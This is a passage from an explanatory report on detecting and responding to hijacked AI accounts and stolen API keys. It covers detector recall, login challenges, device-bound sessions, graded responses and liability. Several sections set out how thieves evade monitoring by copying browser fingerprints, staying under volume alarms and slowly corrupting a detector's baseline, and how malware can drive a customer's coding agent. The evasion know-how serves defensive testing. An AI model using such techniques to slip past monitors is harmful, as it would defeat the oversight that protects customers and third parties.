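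A replay can also use information that nobody had at the time. If a server's bad reputation was recorded only after the theft, the provider must withhold that record from the detector. The provider should also use separate cases to tune the detector and to grade it.

In **random audits**, investigators examine a random sample of the accounts that raised no alarm. In principle this is the fairest method, because every account has a known chance of selection, but missed hijackings can be so rare that even a large audit finds none. After its first check, the invented provider has 40 missed hijackings among 998,840 unflagged organizations, so an audit of 10,000 would find fewer than one on average. If it found none, up to 300 hijackings could still plausibly remain, and the provider could conclude only that its recall was probably above 35%.

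The provider can learn more by sampling most heavily just below the threshold. Suppose 20 of the 40 missed cases are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged organizations. Auditing half of that group would find about 10 of them, and each would count as two in the estimate of missed cases. The other 20 have ordinary scores and would remain almost impossible to find. Auditors also miss careful thieves, which makes the detector look better than it is. Every audit that reads prompts also intrudes on a customer who is almost certainly innocent.

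**Later victim reports** cover real attacks, including some that the detector missed, but they over-represent hijackings that produce large bills. They also arrive late. Unit 42 notes that providers often bill in cycles, so the customer may not learn of the theft until the thief has used many tokens. A provider that calculates March's recall in early April will therefore miss many of March's cases. It should wait several billing cycles before calculating recall, and count each report in the month when the theft began.

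Estimates from staged attacks, decoys, old incidents and billing complaints are mostly biased in the same direction, because all four sources contain too many of the thieves who are easiest to notice. Agreement between them would therefore not prove that recall is high. The provider should report each estimate separately and by class of attack, with the number of cases behind it. Reporting 90% recall on 200 resale cases and 2 detections out of 5 quiet break-ins would be much more useful than reporting a combined recall of 89%.

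### Which error rates AI providers have published

AI companies have published some error rates for monitors that look for harmful content. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a small classifier at the developer Reflection AI. It reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token. At a setting that flagged at most 5% of innocent sessions in a separate set, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. In one test where it ran on an extra chip, it reduced the model's output by only 0.6%, so a provider could feasibly run it on all traffic.

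Those are good results for a first check on content, but they don't measure how well the classifier detects hijacking. If the rates applied to whole organizations, the invented provider would get about 50,000 false alarms a week, and its precision would be below 0.4% even if every thief were doing cyberattacks. The classifier would also usually miss someone who bought access from a reseller and used it to write an essay.

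Anthropic publishes figures on bans and appeals that can easily be mistaken for error rates. Anthropic (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals for July to December 2025. Anthropic (2025) reports 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 successful appeals for January to June 2025. In each period, about 3% of appeals succeeded, and successful appeals equalled 0.1% to 0.15% of bans.

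Neither percentage is a false positive rate, because calculating one requires the number of innocent accounts. The 0.1% probably understates the share of bans that were mistaken, because many people never appeal. The 3% could be too high or too low, since innocent people may be more likely to appeal, but fraudsters may also appeal routinely. The bans cover every kind of violation, with no separate count of hijacked accounts, and appeals can't reveal hijackings that Anthropic failed to notice.

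The EU's Digital Services Act now requires online services to report on their content moderation in a standard format that includes accuracy indicators for automated decisions, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The first reports in this format were due in late February 2026. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only parts of Claude.ai, and even a precise accuracy figure for content moderation wouldn't show how often the company mistakes a hijacker for the legitimate customer.

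No AI provider is known to have published its recall for hijacked accounts, what share of honest customers it wrongly flags, or how long it takes to notice a thief. A company might reasonably fear that thieves would learn what to try next if it published a low recall for one kind of attack. That is a good reason to delay the most detailed figures until it has fixed the weakness, but not to withhold the share of honest customers it has wrongly restricted, because thieves would have little use for that figure.

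## Cut off the thief and keep the customer running

A provider can respond to an alarm with anything from a message to a complete shutdown. It should usually choose the mildest response that stops the thief, because the real customer may have programs running on the same credential. The table covers a business whose access a reseller may be selling. It applies the cost rule from the previous section to invented amounts and assumes each response affects the credential the thief is using.

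| Response | What it stops | What it breaks | Cost if wrong | Loss prevented if right | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the owner | Nothing directly, but the owner may act | Little, unless constant messages teach people to ignore them | $10 | $5,000 | 0.2% |
| Cap spending | Most resale | Honest bursts of work | $250 | $25,000 | 1% |
| Restrict risky tools or costly models | The most harmful or expensive use | Programs that need them | $1,000 | $20,000 | 5% |
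| Demand a step-up check | A thief without the owner's phone or passkey | Work that has to wait for an answer | $2,000 | $26,000 | 7% |
| End sessions | Copied logins | Staff must log in again and may lose unfinished work | $3,000 | $27,000 | 10% |
| Revoke the key | All use of that key | Every program that relies on it | $7,000 | $28,000 | 20% |
| Suspend the organization | All use | Everything the customer runs | $20,000 | $30,000 | 40% |

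An average alarm from the invented provider's first check had a 14% chance of being real. That is high enough to justify every step up to and including ending sessions, but not revoking the key. If an early step works, the later ones prevent less harm, so they need a higher score to be justified.

Taking away the agent's shell during a suspected break-in could stop the attack partway through. If this would cost an honest customer $1,000 but save outsiders $400,000 in a real attack, it makes sense even when the probability of a real attack is only 0.25%.

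A notification helps only if the right person reads it. A thief with an administrator's login can switch off alerts, so the provider should write to several administrators at addresses it had on file before the suspicious activity began. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) points out that when several people share an account, the owner may also struggle to recognize whose login it was. The message should therefore describe the network and program used and the kind of work done. Criminals can imitate such messages, so it is safest to leave out links and ask the reader to open the service in the usual way.

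If the provider caps a whole key at its usual 1,000 calls an hour, a reseller can use up all 1,000 and leave none for the customer's program. It would be better to give the customer's usual servers their normal allowance and set a much smaller one for calls from anywhere else. The provider should also reject excess calls with the standard "too many requests" error. Many programs wait and try again after that error, but stop working if they get one that says the key is invalid.

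On a personal subscription, the cap has to cover purchases as well as use. Claude subscribers can prepay for extra usage and set the balance to top up automatically. A thief could trigger further purchases through this feature, according to Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026).

Restrictions can also be narrow. *Session Hijacked, Bank Account Drained*, an account by a victim, cyborghound, describes how a thief bought three Claude gift subscriptions for $341.12 within about two minutes in April 2026. The victim reports that Claude asked for no extra proof of identity and that strangers redeemed all three codes. Anthropic could have held the codes for a day, or asked for a passkey before the second purchase, while the customer kept using Claude normally. Few honest buyers would mind a one-day delay on gift subscriptions bought in such quick succession.

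### What Google learned from login challenges

The best public figures on step-up checks come from Google. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) covers more than 350,000 challenges that Google presented to hijackers between February and May 2018. Of these, 300,000 went to bots trying passwords in bulk, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers targeting a particular victim.

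The last column of the table shows how often people logging in from a new device or network passed the same challenge. The ranges are 95% margins of error, shown only where they are wide.

| Challenge | Bots blocked | Phishers blocked | Targeted attackers blocked | Users who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "Yes" on a registered phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) | 38% |
| Enter a code from a text message | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) | 62% |
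| Enter a code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | Too few cases | 5% |
| Name the backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% (±26) | 66% |
| Name the registered phone number | 100% (±16) | 26% | 50% (±20) | 65% |
| Name the last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% | Too few cases | 77% (±7) |

Security keys, small devices that a user plugs in or taps, blocked every attack in the sample, but the sample was small and included only two targeted attacks.

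The questions that were easiest for real users were mostly also the easiest for phishers, because a fake login page can ask for a phone number as well as a password. The phone prompt probably worked better than the text message because it showed the device type and location of the person trying to log in, which a text containing only a code does not. A victim who sees an unfamiliar computer in another country can refuse the login.

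Among real users who responded to the phone prompt, 87% passed. Most who failed the challenge gave up or tried a different one rather than answering wrongly, often perhaps because their phone was somewhere else. In a separate experiment, 38% of users had no phone at hand when challenged, according to Google (2019).

Overall, 52% of challenged logins failed in the first session, but within a week 97.3% of challenged users had got into their accounts, slightly more than the 95.8% of users who faced only a password. Some of the failed logins were probably hijackers' attempts, so the 52% overstates how often honest users failed. The 97.3% may overstate how many users could pass a challenge, since some got in by going back to a familiar device.

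If the invented provider challenged the 1,000 honest customers its first check flags each week, and they behaved like Google's users, about 520 would fail at first and 27 would still be locked out a week later. Losing access for a week is a nuisance for someone with a personal subscription but could ruin a company whose product runs on the account, so the provider needs a person who can let customers back in.

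Doerfler and colleagues also report that once a phisher had got into an account, Google's system did not challenge later logins of the same kind. Any provider could accidentally build in the same weakness. Passing a challenge should lower the risk score only temporarily, so that the thief's computer doesn't become a permanently trusted device.

These block rates are eight years old and apply to thieves who had a password. Login challenges protect infostealer victims less well. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* reports that the usual login challenge across online services is a code sent by email, which a thief who has copied the victim's email session can read. If the thief has also copied the AI session, there is no login to challenge. Newer defenses therefore protect the session itself.

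### Sessions that work on only one device

With a device-bound session, a copied session token soon stops working anywhere except on the owner's computer. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, describe how this works in Google's Chrome browser:

1. After login, the browser creates a pair of matching keys. The private key stays in a security chip that will not release it, and the website gets the public key.
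2. The website issues a session token that lasts only a short time, such as five minutes.
3. When the token expires, the website sends the browser a fresh challenge. The browser signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key before issuing another token.

A thief can still use a copied token for the few minutes before it expires, but can't renew it. A failed attempt to renew is also good evidence that someone has copied the session, and would be a much clearer signal than an unfamiliar network.

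Google reports a "significant reduction in session theft" since it began using Device Bound Session Credentials, but gives no figure. In May 2026 it turned them on by default for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows (Google, *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials*, 2026).

Coverage elsewhere is patchy. *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* (Delitz, 2025), a login-software company's guide updated in October 2026, lists support in Chrome and Microsoft's Edge on Windows and Mac computers, but none on phones or Linux. Apple has announced no plans for Safari, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposes the design.

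Each website also has to add the method to its own servers. Helme reports in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* that the web-monitoring service Report URI had extended its trial to 10% of users. Browsers that don't support the method keep using ordinary sessions, so an AI provider could adopt it now without locking anyone out, but customers on those browsers would get no extra protection.

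The method also fails against malware that stays on the computer and works through the owner's browser or coding agent, because the chip will sign for any software running on the machine.

### A program has no phone to check

If a program sends a request with an API key and the provider asks for a code instead of returning the model's answer, the program treats the reply as an error. At night, there may be nobody awake to deal with it. The customer could store a second secret for the program to send automatically, but a thief who copied the key from a settings file could probably copy that too.

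A provider can ask an administrator instead. It might ask whether the administrator expected a key normally used from one cloud network to be used from another to scan a retail chain's computers. While it waits for an answer, the provider can keep serving the customer's usual servers and hold back only the new activity. This delays a customer who has just moved its program, but barely affects one whose key has leaked, because its usual servers keep running. The administrator should approve the new activity with a passkey, since a thief may have copied the administrator's session.

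A customer can avoid the wait by listing the network addresses that may use a key, so that the provider rejects calls from anywhere else. This works much better for a program on the company's own servers than for one on a developer's laptop or on rented machines whose addresses change. If the list includes all of a cloud company's addresses, the thief can rent a server there and use the key from it.

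Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. In June, Anthropic introduced temporary tokens as an alternative to permanent keys. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* says the tokens last between one minute and 24 hours, with a default of one hour. Before issuing a token, Anthropic checks the identity of the program requesting it against rules the customer has set.

Short-lived tokens help most when time passes between the theft and the misuse. If a batch of infostealer data goes on sale three weeks after the theft, any one-hour token in it has already expired. Short-lived tokens help less against a thief who starts at once. The calls in Google's eight-hour resale case ran at about 1,040 a minute, and at that rate a fresh one-hour token would allow up to 62,400 calls.

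The customer can also weaken the protection by mistake. If an old API key remains in the program's settings, Anthropic's software uses the key and ignores the new method without warning, so a company could believe it had stopped using permanent keys while all its traffic still depended on one. If a rule accepts too many identities, a thief who breaks into a minor program could get a token meant for an important one.

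OpenAI offers a stricter arrangement that ties a token to a machine's identity. According to OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates*, the program must present a short-lived token and a certificate (a digital identity document), and it must hold the certificate's private key. A copied token is useless without that key. But if the key sits in an ordinary file, malware can copy both, so the key belongs in a security chip or a similar store. OpenAI's coding agent Codex doesn't support the certificate method.

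### Anthropic's action in August 2026

Anthropic's response to the theft of Claude sessions is the clearest public example of a provider cutting off thieves without closing their victims' accounts. In late August 2026, it told affected users by email that it had detected the activity, signed out the sessions involved and removed their saved payment cards. It had also refunded the Claude charges it identified as unauthorized, according to Kovacs in *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections*.

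Signing users out ended the copied sessions. Removing their cards stopped thieves from buying extra usage, as Engadget explains. Owners kept their plans until the end of the billing period, Paganini reports, and had to add a card again only if they wanted to renew or buy more. An honest user whom Anthropic flagged by mistake needed only a few minutes to log in again and, if necessary, re-enter a card.

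None of this removed the malware. Anthropic emailed users to say that a computer they used with Claude was probably still infected, and that Anthropic might sign them out again if it saw more misuse. It asked them to clean the computer first, so that the malware couldn't copy the new session. They were then asked to secure the email account they used for Claude, change the passwords saved in their browsers, and add a card last, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*. Anthropic had found no sign that phones or tablets were involved.

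That order is sensible but depends on the user following it. Many people will want to get back to work before they scan for malware, and a scan can miss it. The provider could reduce the risk by blocking purchases for a week after the new login and watching for a second copy of the session.

InternetUA's *Anthropic почала примусово виходити з акаунтів користувачів Claude* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not disclose how many users it had signed out. Anthropic also hasn't published how many of them it flagged by mistake, how long the thieves had been inside the accounts, or how many accounts they got back into. The sign-outs show that Anthropic can detect some copied sessions, but not whether it caught most of them or very few.

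### When revoking one key is not enough

Revoking a stolen key works if the key is all the thief has. But a thief who took a developer's login may have created extra keys, as Unit 42 warns, or invited a new member to the organization. Newer login methods also let an administrator tell Anthropic to trust an outside identity system. A thief with administrator access could register their own system, which is less visible than a new key or member, and keep getting new tokens after the customer has deleted every key.

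Logging out of all sessions may not end all access either. The victim of the gift-subscription fraud cites a public bug report of Claude Code tokens that still worked three to four days after a user chose to log out of all sessions. The victim never found out how the thief got in, so the bug may have played no part in that theft. Providers should still test that their logout button also ends access for coding tools, phone apps and connected services.

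For a business, this order closes the gaps:

1. **Limit the damage.** The provider caps calls from unfamiliar networks and blocks new keys, members, trusted identity systems and higher limits. It keeps the logs, which the customer will need later.
2. **Take back control from a clean device.** The administrators secure their email and company logins, end all sessions and set up passkeys. They should not use the infected computer for this, because the malware would copy the new passwords.
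3. **Find everything the thief could have added.** The provider lists every key, member, trusted system and changed setting since the earliest possible date of the theft, which may be weeks before the first alarm. The customer deletes whatever it doesn't recognize.
4. **Clean or replace the infected computer**, or remove the poisoned software package. New keys put there any earlier would leak as well.
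5. **Replace the stolen key.** The customer creates a new credential, moves its programs to it, checks that they work, and then revokes the old key.
6. **Keep watching.** The provider treats any further call with the old key as it would a call with a decoy key, and checks which other accounts the caller is using. It lifts the caps once the customer's traffic looks normal.

The customer can do the fourth step at the same time as the second and third if it has enough staff. But if it revokes the stolen key first and does nothing else, it may break its own product while the thief keeps using the service with a spare key.

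Sometimes the provider can't wait until the fifth step to revoke the old key. Suppose that moving the programs takes two hours, and that an outage of that length would cost the customer $7,000. If the thief spends $4,000 an hour, waiting adds $8,000 to the bill, so revoking the key immediately is slightly cheaper. If a cap holds the thief to $50 an hour, waiting costs only $100. When the thief is using the account to break into other people's systems, the harm to those people usually outweighs the harm from the outage, and the provider should revoke the key at once.

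### Who pays for the theft

Payment law protects consumers fairly well when a thief uses their card. In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive normally requires a bank to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has good reason to suspect the customer of fraud. In the United States, federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50. A consumer who quickly reports the theft of a debit card also loses at most $50, but one who waits can lose much more.

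The legal deadline doesn't guarantee a quick refund. The victim of the gift-subscription fraud, who is covered by Dutch law, contacted Anthropic and the bank. The bank asked for a police report. Eleven days after the victim opened a case with Anthropic, neither had made a decision. This is one person's account, and the final outcome isn't known.

These laws cover bills for stolen API use much less well. When a thief buys a gift subscription, the owner never agreed to the payment. But a company with an API account has usually agreed to let the provider charge it for whatever its keys use, so its bank may regard the charge as authorized. The dispute is then about the contract with the provider, and terms of service often put this risk on the customer. For example, Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 made account holders responsible for all activity under their accounts.

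| Loss | Who is likely to pay first | Customer's main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Thief buys something with a consumer's saved card | The consumer, until a refund | Refund from the bank or the AI provider |
| Thief uses up a subscription's allowance | The provider pays for the computing; the customer loses the use | Restored allowance or a credit, if the provider offers one |
| Thief runs up an API bill | The business | Contract terms or the provider's goodwill |
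| Thief breaks into another company | The other company | Possibly a lawsuit, if it can find out which service the thief used |

Reported outcomes follow the same pattern. Anthropic refunded subscribers in August, while Unit 42 writes that organizations with stolen API keys have very little recourse for recovering what they were billed. Besides the nearly $1 million loss described earlier, Okta mentions a $25,000 bill for a software architect and $600,000 in credits that an AI testing organization lost through one stolen key. Okta doesn't report whether the provider forgave any of these losses. Nobody has published how often providers refuse refund requests, and customers who get a refund may have less reason to talk about it.

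### Whether liability leads to better detection

One argument for making providers pay for stolen use is that whoever bears a loss will spend money to prevent it. The provider sees traffic from all its customers and can build one detector for everyone, while each customer sees only its own bills. Suppose a resale detector costs $2 million a year and prevents $10 million in stolen use. The provider gains little beyond goodwill if customers bear the losses, but if it has to refund them, it saves five times what it spends on the detector.

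How a provider charges affects its financial incentive to notice theft quickly. If a thief drains a subscription, the provider supplies more computing for the same monthly price. The incentive is weaker when a thief uses an API key, because the provider can bill the owner for the usage, though it may refund a good customer to keep their business.

Full refunds would have drawbacks too. A customer who never pays for theft has less reason to keep keys out of public code, and a dishonest one could run up a bill and blame a thief. Providers might also block too many honest customers, since blocking would save them refunds while the customers suffered the interruptions. Under a fairer split, the customer would pay for stolen usage up to a spending cap it chose, and the provider would pay for anything above the cap or after the customer reported the theft. The provider could also compensate customers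 it suspended by mistake, which would give it a reason to avoid false alarms.

Even a well-designed refund rule would do almost nothing about quiet attacks, because most of their victims are outsiders. Suppose a detector for break-ins costs $3 million a year and prevents $100,000 in stolen use and $30 million in damage to other companies. A provider liable only for the stolen use would lose $2.9 million a year on the detector, even though it prevents ten times as much damage as it costs.

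The other companies could sue, but they would have to learn which provider's model the thief had used and prove that a reasonable detector would have stopped the attack in time. Much of the evidence would be in the provider's logs. Lawmakers could instead require providers to monitor for hijacking regardless of who bears the loss, as the EU already does for payment companies. An inspector would then need a way to test whether the monitoring works, since a low number of reported break-ins could mean that the provider is failing to detect them.

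## Test the detector against a thief who imitates the customer

An inspector could test a provider's monitoring by staging hijackings in which the thief imitates the customer. Almost any detector looks good against a careless thief, but real thieves can copy the customer's device, keep to the customer's usual hours or take only a little at a time. For each signal, the test should measure what the thief must do or give up to imitate the customer, and how much the imitation lowers recall.

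Suppose a provider's staff stage 100 hijackings from an unfamiliar network and the detector catches 80. When they repeat the attacks from the customer's own network, changing nothing else, it catches 50, so copying the network lowers recall by 30 percentage points. How much that matters depends on how many thieves can do it. The estimates below of what a thief would need are rough judgments.

| Signal | What the thief needs | Cost of imitation |
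|---|---|---|
| Client software | The name of the customer's program | Almost nothing |
| Browser and device | A copy of the browser's details | A few dollars |
| City or country | A connection through a machine there | Low |
| Exact network address | Access to the customer's computer or network | High from outside; nothing for malware already there |
| Volume | Patience, or more keys | A slower job, or more keys to steal |
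| Kind of work | Knowledge of the customer's past work | The thief gives up work that looks different |
| Links to other accounts | Separate servers and programs | Rises with every key |

### Stolen device profiles are cheap

Criminals have for years sold the data and software needed to imitate an account's owner. *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2020) studied an invitation-only Russian market that offered profiles of about 262,000 people. A profile could include passwords, login cookies and a browser fingerprint, the combination of details, such as fonts and screen size, that distinguishes one browser from another. The market also supplied software that reproduced the victim's browser on the buyer's computer. Half of the profiles cost $5 or less. Malware on the victims' computers kept the profiles updated, so changing a password didn't necessarily make a profile useless.

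Buyers paid much more for the accounts than for the disguise. A fingerprint taken directly from the victim's device added between $0.55 and $1.31 to a profile's price, while access to a cryptocurrency account added at least $10. For ethical reasons, Campobasso and Allodi bought no profiles, so they couldn't check whether the disguises worked. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023), which measured sales on the same market, notes that the market takes a profile off sale once someone buys it. A provider therefore can't count on several buyers using the same profile and exposing one another.

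The researchers also had to disguise their activity, because the market watched for people copying its listings and banned five of their eleven accounts. They avoided further bans by collecting for about six hours a day instead of around the clock and by pausing between pages as a person would. At that pace they could collect full details of only about 5% of the profiles.

In *Phish in Sheep's Clothing*, Lin, Ilia and colleagues (2022) tested whether a copied fingerprint works by logging in to their own accounts from a second device that imitated the first. Of the 300 websites they tested, 16 used browser details to recognize a customer's device, and the imitation worked on 10 of these, including a bank. The other six accepted only network addresses that the customer had used before. Requiring an address in the same city was too weak, since a thief can easily get one.

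One of the six websites dropped its address check during the study, and a copied session then worked from any device. A provider should therefore repeat these tests whenever it changes its login system.

Phishing pages increasingly collect the browser details a thief needs to imitate a customer. From May 2020 to April 2021, 22% of pages imitating one bank gathered every detail needed to pass the bank's device check, compared with about 2% in two earlier collections of such pages. Sanchez-Rola, Bilge and colleagues (2023), in *Rods with Laser Beams*, found that the share of phishing pages using fingerprinting doubled between the first and last months of their study.

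None of these studies tested an AI service, but thieves now have similar tools for AI sessions, and new protections may not stop them for long. Okta reports that Google began encrypting sensitive data in Chrome in 2024 and that infostealer developers quickly found ways around it. A provider should assume that a thief with a stolen session can also imitate the customer's browser. A familiar browser is therefore weak evidence of innocence, but an unfamiliar one is still worth noticing because many thieves won't bother to imitate the customer's.

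### Payments shaped like the victim's

The best measurements of imitated behaviour come from banking. In *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (2018), Carminati, Polino and colleagues tested BankSealer, which ranks payments by how much they differ from a customer's past payments. They added artificial frauds to real payments from a large Italian bank and counted how many ranked in the top 1%.

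For customers with enough history, BankSealer caught 91% of payments that a thief made from another device in Italy to an Italian account. It caught only 45% when malware on the customer's computer diverted their own payments to an Italian account. The diverted payments also kept the customer's usual amounts and timing, so the device explains only part of the drop. A single model of all customers caught 77% in the first attack and 18% in the second, which is a good reason to model each customer separately.

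The researchers then simulated a thief who understood BankSealer and had seen the customer's payment history. This thief designed payments to get an unremarkable risk score and made only one in a hundred of them. The top 1% of the ranking contained about 20% of these frauds, and the top 5% contained all of them. To catch them all, the bank would have had to review five times as many payments as in the top 1%, and more than nine in ten of those would have been honest. The disguise also reduced the amount stolen to roughly a hundredth of what it would otherwise have been.

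A second study, *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020), gave the thief less information. This thief didn't know which detector the bank used, but had a month of the victim's payments and some old bank data. The thief used these to train a substitute detector and made only payments that the substitute accepted.

The results depended on the bank's choice of detector. Against a random forest, which combines many decision trees, 60% to 63% of the payments got through. But each attack involved several payments, so the bank still noticed 68% to 93% of the attacks. Against logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum of the signals, almost every payment got through and the bank noticed at most 5% of the attacks.

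Repeated attempts expose the thief less often than they would if each attempt had an independent chance of being caught. In the scenario with the smallest payments, the thief made about 12 payments per victim, and each had a 37% chance of raising an alarm. The bank noticed 93% of the attacks, but it would have noticed 99.6% if those chances were independent. If one imitation gets past a customer's profile, the next one probably will too. An AI provider should therefore measure recall over whole agent runs rather than calculate it from the recall for single requests.

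Knowing which features the detectors used helped the thief very little. A thief who knew everything, including the training data and the model's settings, escaped all six detectors every time. The provider should guard the training data and settings closely, but these results give it little reason to hide its overall error rates.

Researchers working with one banking group created the artificial frauds used in both studies. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which presents a newer attack based on reinforcement learning, notes that both studies assume the thief can see the customer's past transactions. At an AI service, how much of the customer's history a thief can see depends on what they stole. A login session may expose years of conversations, and an administrator's login may show daily usage, but someone with only an API key may know nothing about the owner's traffic. Asking for a passkey before showing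 usage records would make imitation harder with little inconvenience to honest customers.

### How much a thief can take by staying small

In a hypothetical example, a customer uses 10 million tokens a day on average, with a standard deviation of 2 million. If the provider raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, or 16 million tokens, a thief can use about 6 million tokens on a typical day without setting it off.

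An average over 30 days varies much less than a single day's total. If the days are independent and the customer's use is stable, the standard deviation of the average is 2 million / √30, or about 365,000 tokens. An alarm set three standard deviations above the customer's normal average leaves the thief only about 1.1 million tokens a day. A job that needs 600 million tokens a day would take about 550 stolen keys from customers of this size, compared with about 100 under the daily alarm.

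Even these allowances overstate what a thief can take, because the thief would need to know how much the customer will use to take the full amount without crossing the line. The table shows what happens to a thief who adds the same amount every day, if the customer's daily use follows a bell curve.

| Extra tokens a day | Daily alarm goes off within 30 days | 30-day alarm goes off | Keys needed for the job |
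|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.1% | – |
| 200,000 | 5% | 0.7% | 3,000 |
| 1.1 million | 19% | 50% | About 550 |
| 2 million | 50% | 99% | 300 |
| 6 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 100 |

The thief can always avoid a volume alarm by taking less from each key, but then needs more keys to get the same total, and a larger pool of keys is easier to detect in other ways. For example, if one in every hundred keys available to the thief is a decoy, a pool of 100 keys has a 63% chance of containing at least one decoy, and a pool of 550 has a 99.6% chance.

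Sharing servers and programs across the pool of stolen keys can also help the provider link the accounts. The provider can then average use over the whole suspicious group. With the thief's use spread over 3,000 keys, each customer's use rises by only 2%, but if the customers' use varies independently, the group's 30-day average rises by 30 times its normal variation. In practice many customers are busy at the same times, so the provider should compare the group with similar customers outside it.

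This works against resale, but a break-in needs so few tokens that no sensible volume alarm would catch it.

The calculation also depends on stable use. If busy days tend to follow busy days, with a correlation of 0.5, the 30-day alarm must allow for about 1.9 million tokens a day instead of 1.1 million.

Uncertainty about growth weakens the alarm more. Suppose the error in the provider's forecast of next month's use has a standard deviation of 10%, or 1 million tokens a day. The combined standard deviation is √(1² + 0.365²), or about 1.06 million. The thief can now take about 3.2 million tokens a day before reaching the three-standard-deviation threshold, so the job needs only about 190 keys.

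Measuring traffic from unfamiliar networks separately would recover much of the lost recall. If 1% of this customer's tokens normally come through such networks, that traffic averages 100,000 tokens a day. A thief who adds 1.1 million tokens through them multiplies it by twelve, however fast the customer's main program is growing. To avoid this increase, the thief has to imitate the customer's network as well as its volume.

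### Slow corruption of the baseline

A patient thief can also exploit a baseline that is regularly updated. Suppose the provider compares each month's average with the previous month's and raises an alarm if it has risen by more than 1.5 million tokens a day. A thief who starts by taking 500,000 tokens a day and adds another 500,000 each month would be taking 6 million a day by the twelfth month. For the same invented customer, the chance of an alarm during that year is only about one in four, because each month's theft becomes part of the next month's baseline.

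The hijackings described in earlier sections lasted weeks, not a year, so this is probably less dangerous than ordinary resale. A shorter version could still help a thief who wants to keep a valuable account.

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated such an attack in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, using real payments from an Italian bank. Over eight weeks, a thief attacked 30 customers, starting with payments that resembled the victims' own and gradually stealing more. The bank's detector kept retraining on the payments it had accepted, including the frauds it had missed. It never caught a thief who knew everything about it. When the thief knew little about it, the detector eventually protected between 53% and 91% of the victims, depending on the model and the thief's strategy, but the average total theft still ranged from about €42,000 to €388,000.

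One remedy is to keep a frozen baseline from a period when the provider has good reason to believe the account was safe, and to compare new activity with that baseline as well as with the previous month's activity. In the example above, usage would be 2.5 million tokens above the frozen baseline by the fifth month, and the chance of an alarm in that month alone would be about 97%.

Legitimate growth also moves a customer's usage away from a frozen baseline. The provider could ask an administrator to confirm the growth with a passkey and then choose a new reference period. The provider should show the administrator where the extra traffic came from, because someone who sees only a larger total may assume that the company's own program produced it.

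The provider can also wait, perhaps for 60 days, before adding new activity to the baseline, so that the customer has time to see a bill and report a theft. During the wait, every legitimate change in the customer's activity still looks new and may cause more alarms. Retraining less often does not have the same effect. In the bank simulation, updating every two weeks instead of every week made little difference, probably because both schedules let the detector learn from frauds that nobody had reported. When the provider confirms a theft, it should rebuild the baseline without any activity since the earliest likely break-in.

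Paladini and colleagues also trained the detector on imitations. They altered legitimate payments to resemble a careful thief's, labelled them as fraud and added the ones the detector missed to its training data. When the thief had limited knowledge, this raised the share of victims the random forest protected from between 84% and 91% to at least 96%. The method requires some data known to be free of theft, and it raised false alarms by 13% to 83%. For the invented provider with 1,000 false alarms a week, that would mean 130 to 830 more each week. One of the six detectors sometimes did worse after the extra training, so a provider should test the method before relying on it.

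### Small jobs on the customer's own machine

The hardest thief to detect works from the customer's own computer and asks the AI service for very little. The malware in the Nx attack came close because it ran the victim's own tools, but it searched for secrets in an obvious way. A quieter version might read one folder a day while the owner was working.

A badly designed score would treat use of the customer's own computer as evidence of innocence. In the worked example for the invented key, a call from the usual network and client had a likelihood ratio of about 0.011. In a later example, the first scan of an outside network had a ratio of 100. Multiplying the two gives about 1.1, so the familiar computer almost cancels out the evidence from the scan.

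The provider can avoid this by scoring a distant thief and malware on the customer's machine as separate possibilities. Malware uses the same network and client as the owner, so those signals have a ratio of about 1 for this kind of attack. Suppose malware is controlling the tools on one account in 10,000 and the scan still has a ratio of 100. The scan then raises the probability of this kind of attack to about 1%. That is too low to justify suspending the customer, but under the earlier cost example it is high enough to justify removing the agent's shell access.

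The signals that remain depend on what the malware makes the agent do. The agent may open files that the current project doesn't need, contact an unfamiliar server or use its tools in an unusual order. If the same malware has infected many customers, similar instructions may appear across their accounts. The customer has evidence that the provider lacks, such as which program started the agent and whether anyone was at the keyboard.

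No detector can separate two kinds of activity that look the same. Let p(x) be the share of honest sessions that look like x, and q(x) the share of sessions with malware that do. For any alarm based on x:

recall − false positive rate ≤ ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Suppose 2% of sessions with malware contain activity that never appears in honest sessions, and the rest match honest sessions exactly. The right-hand side is then 0.02, so at a false positive rate of 0.1%, recall for a single session can't exceed 2.1%. A longer attack gives the detector more chances. Over 100 independent sessions, the probability that at least one contains such activity is 87%, but by then the thief may already have what they wanted.

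In these cases, limiting what the agent can do may be more useful than continuing to improve the detector. A company could require approval on a separate phone before any agent opens a password store or sends files to a new destination. It should also control that setting centrally, so malware on one laptop can't turn it off. Requiring approval would interrupt some legitimate work, so it suits a few dangerous actions better than every use of a shell.

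### Does AI help the imitator or the defender more?

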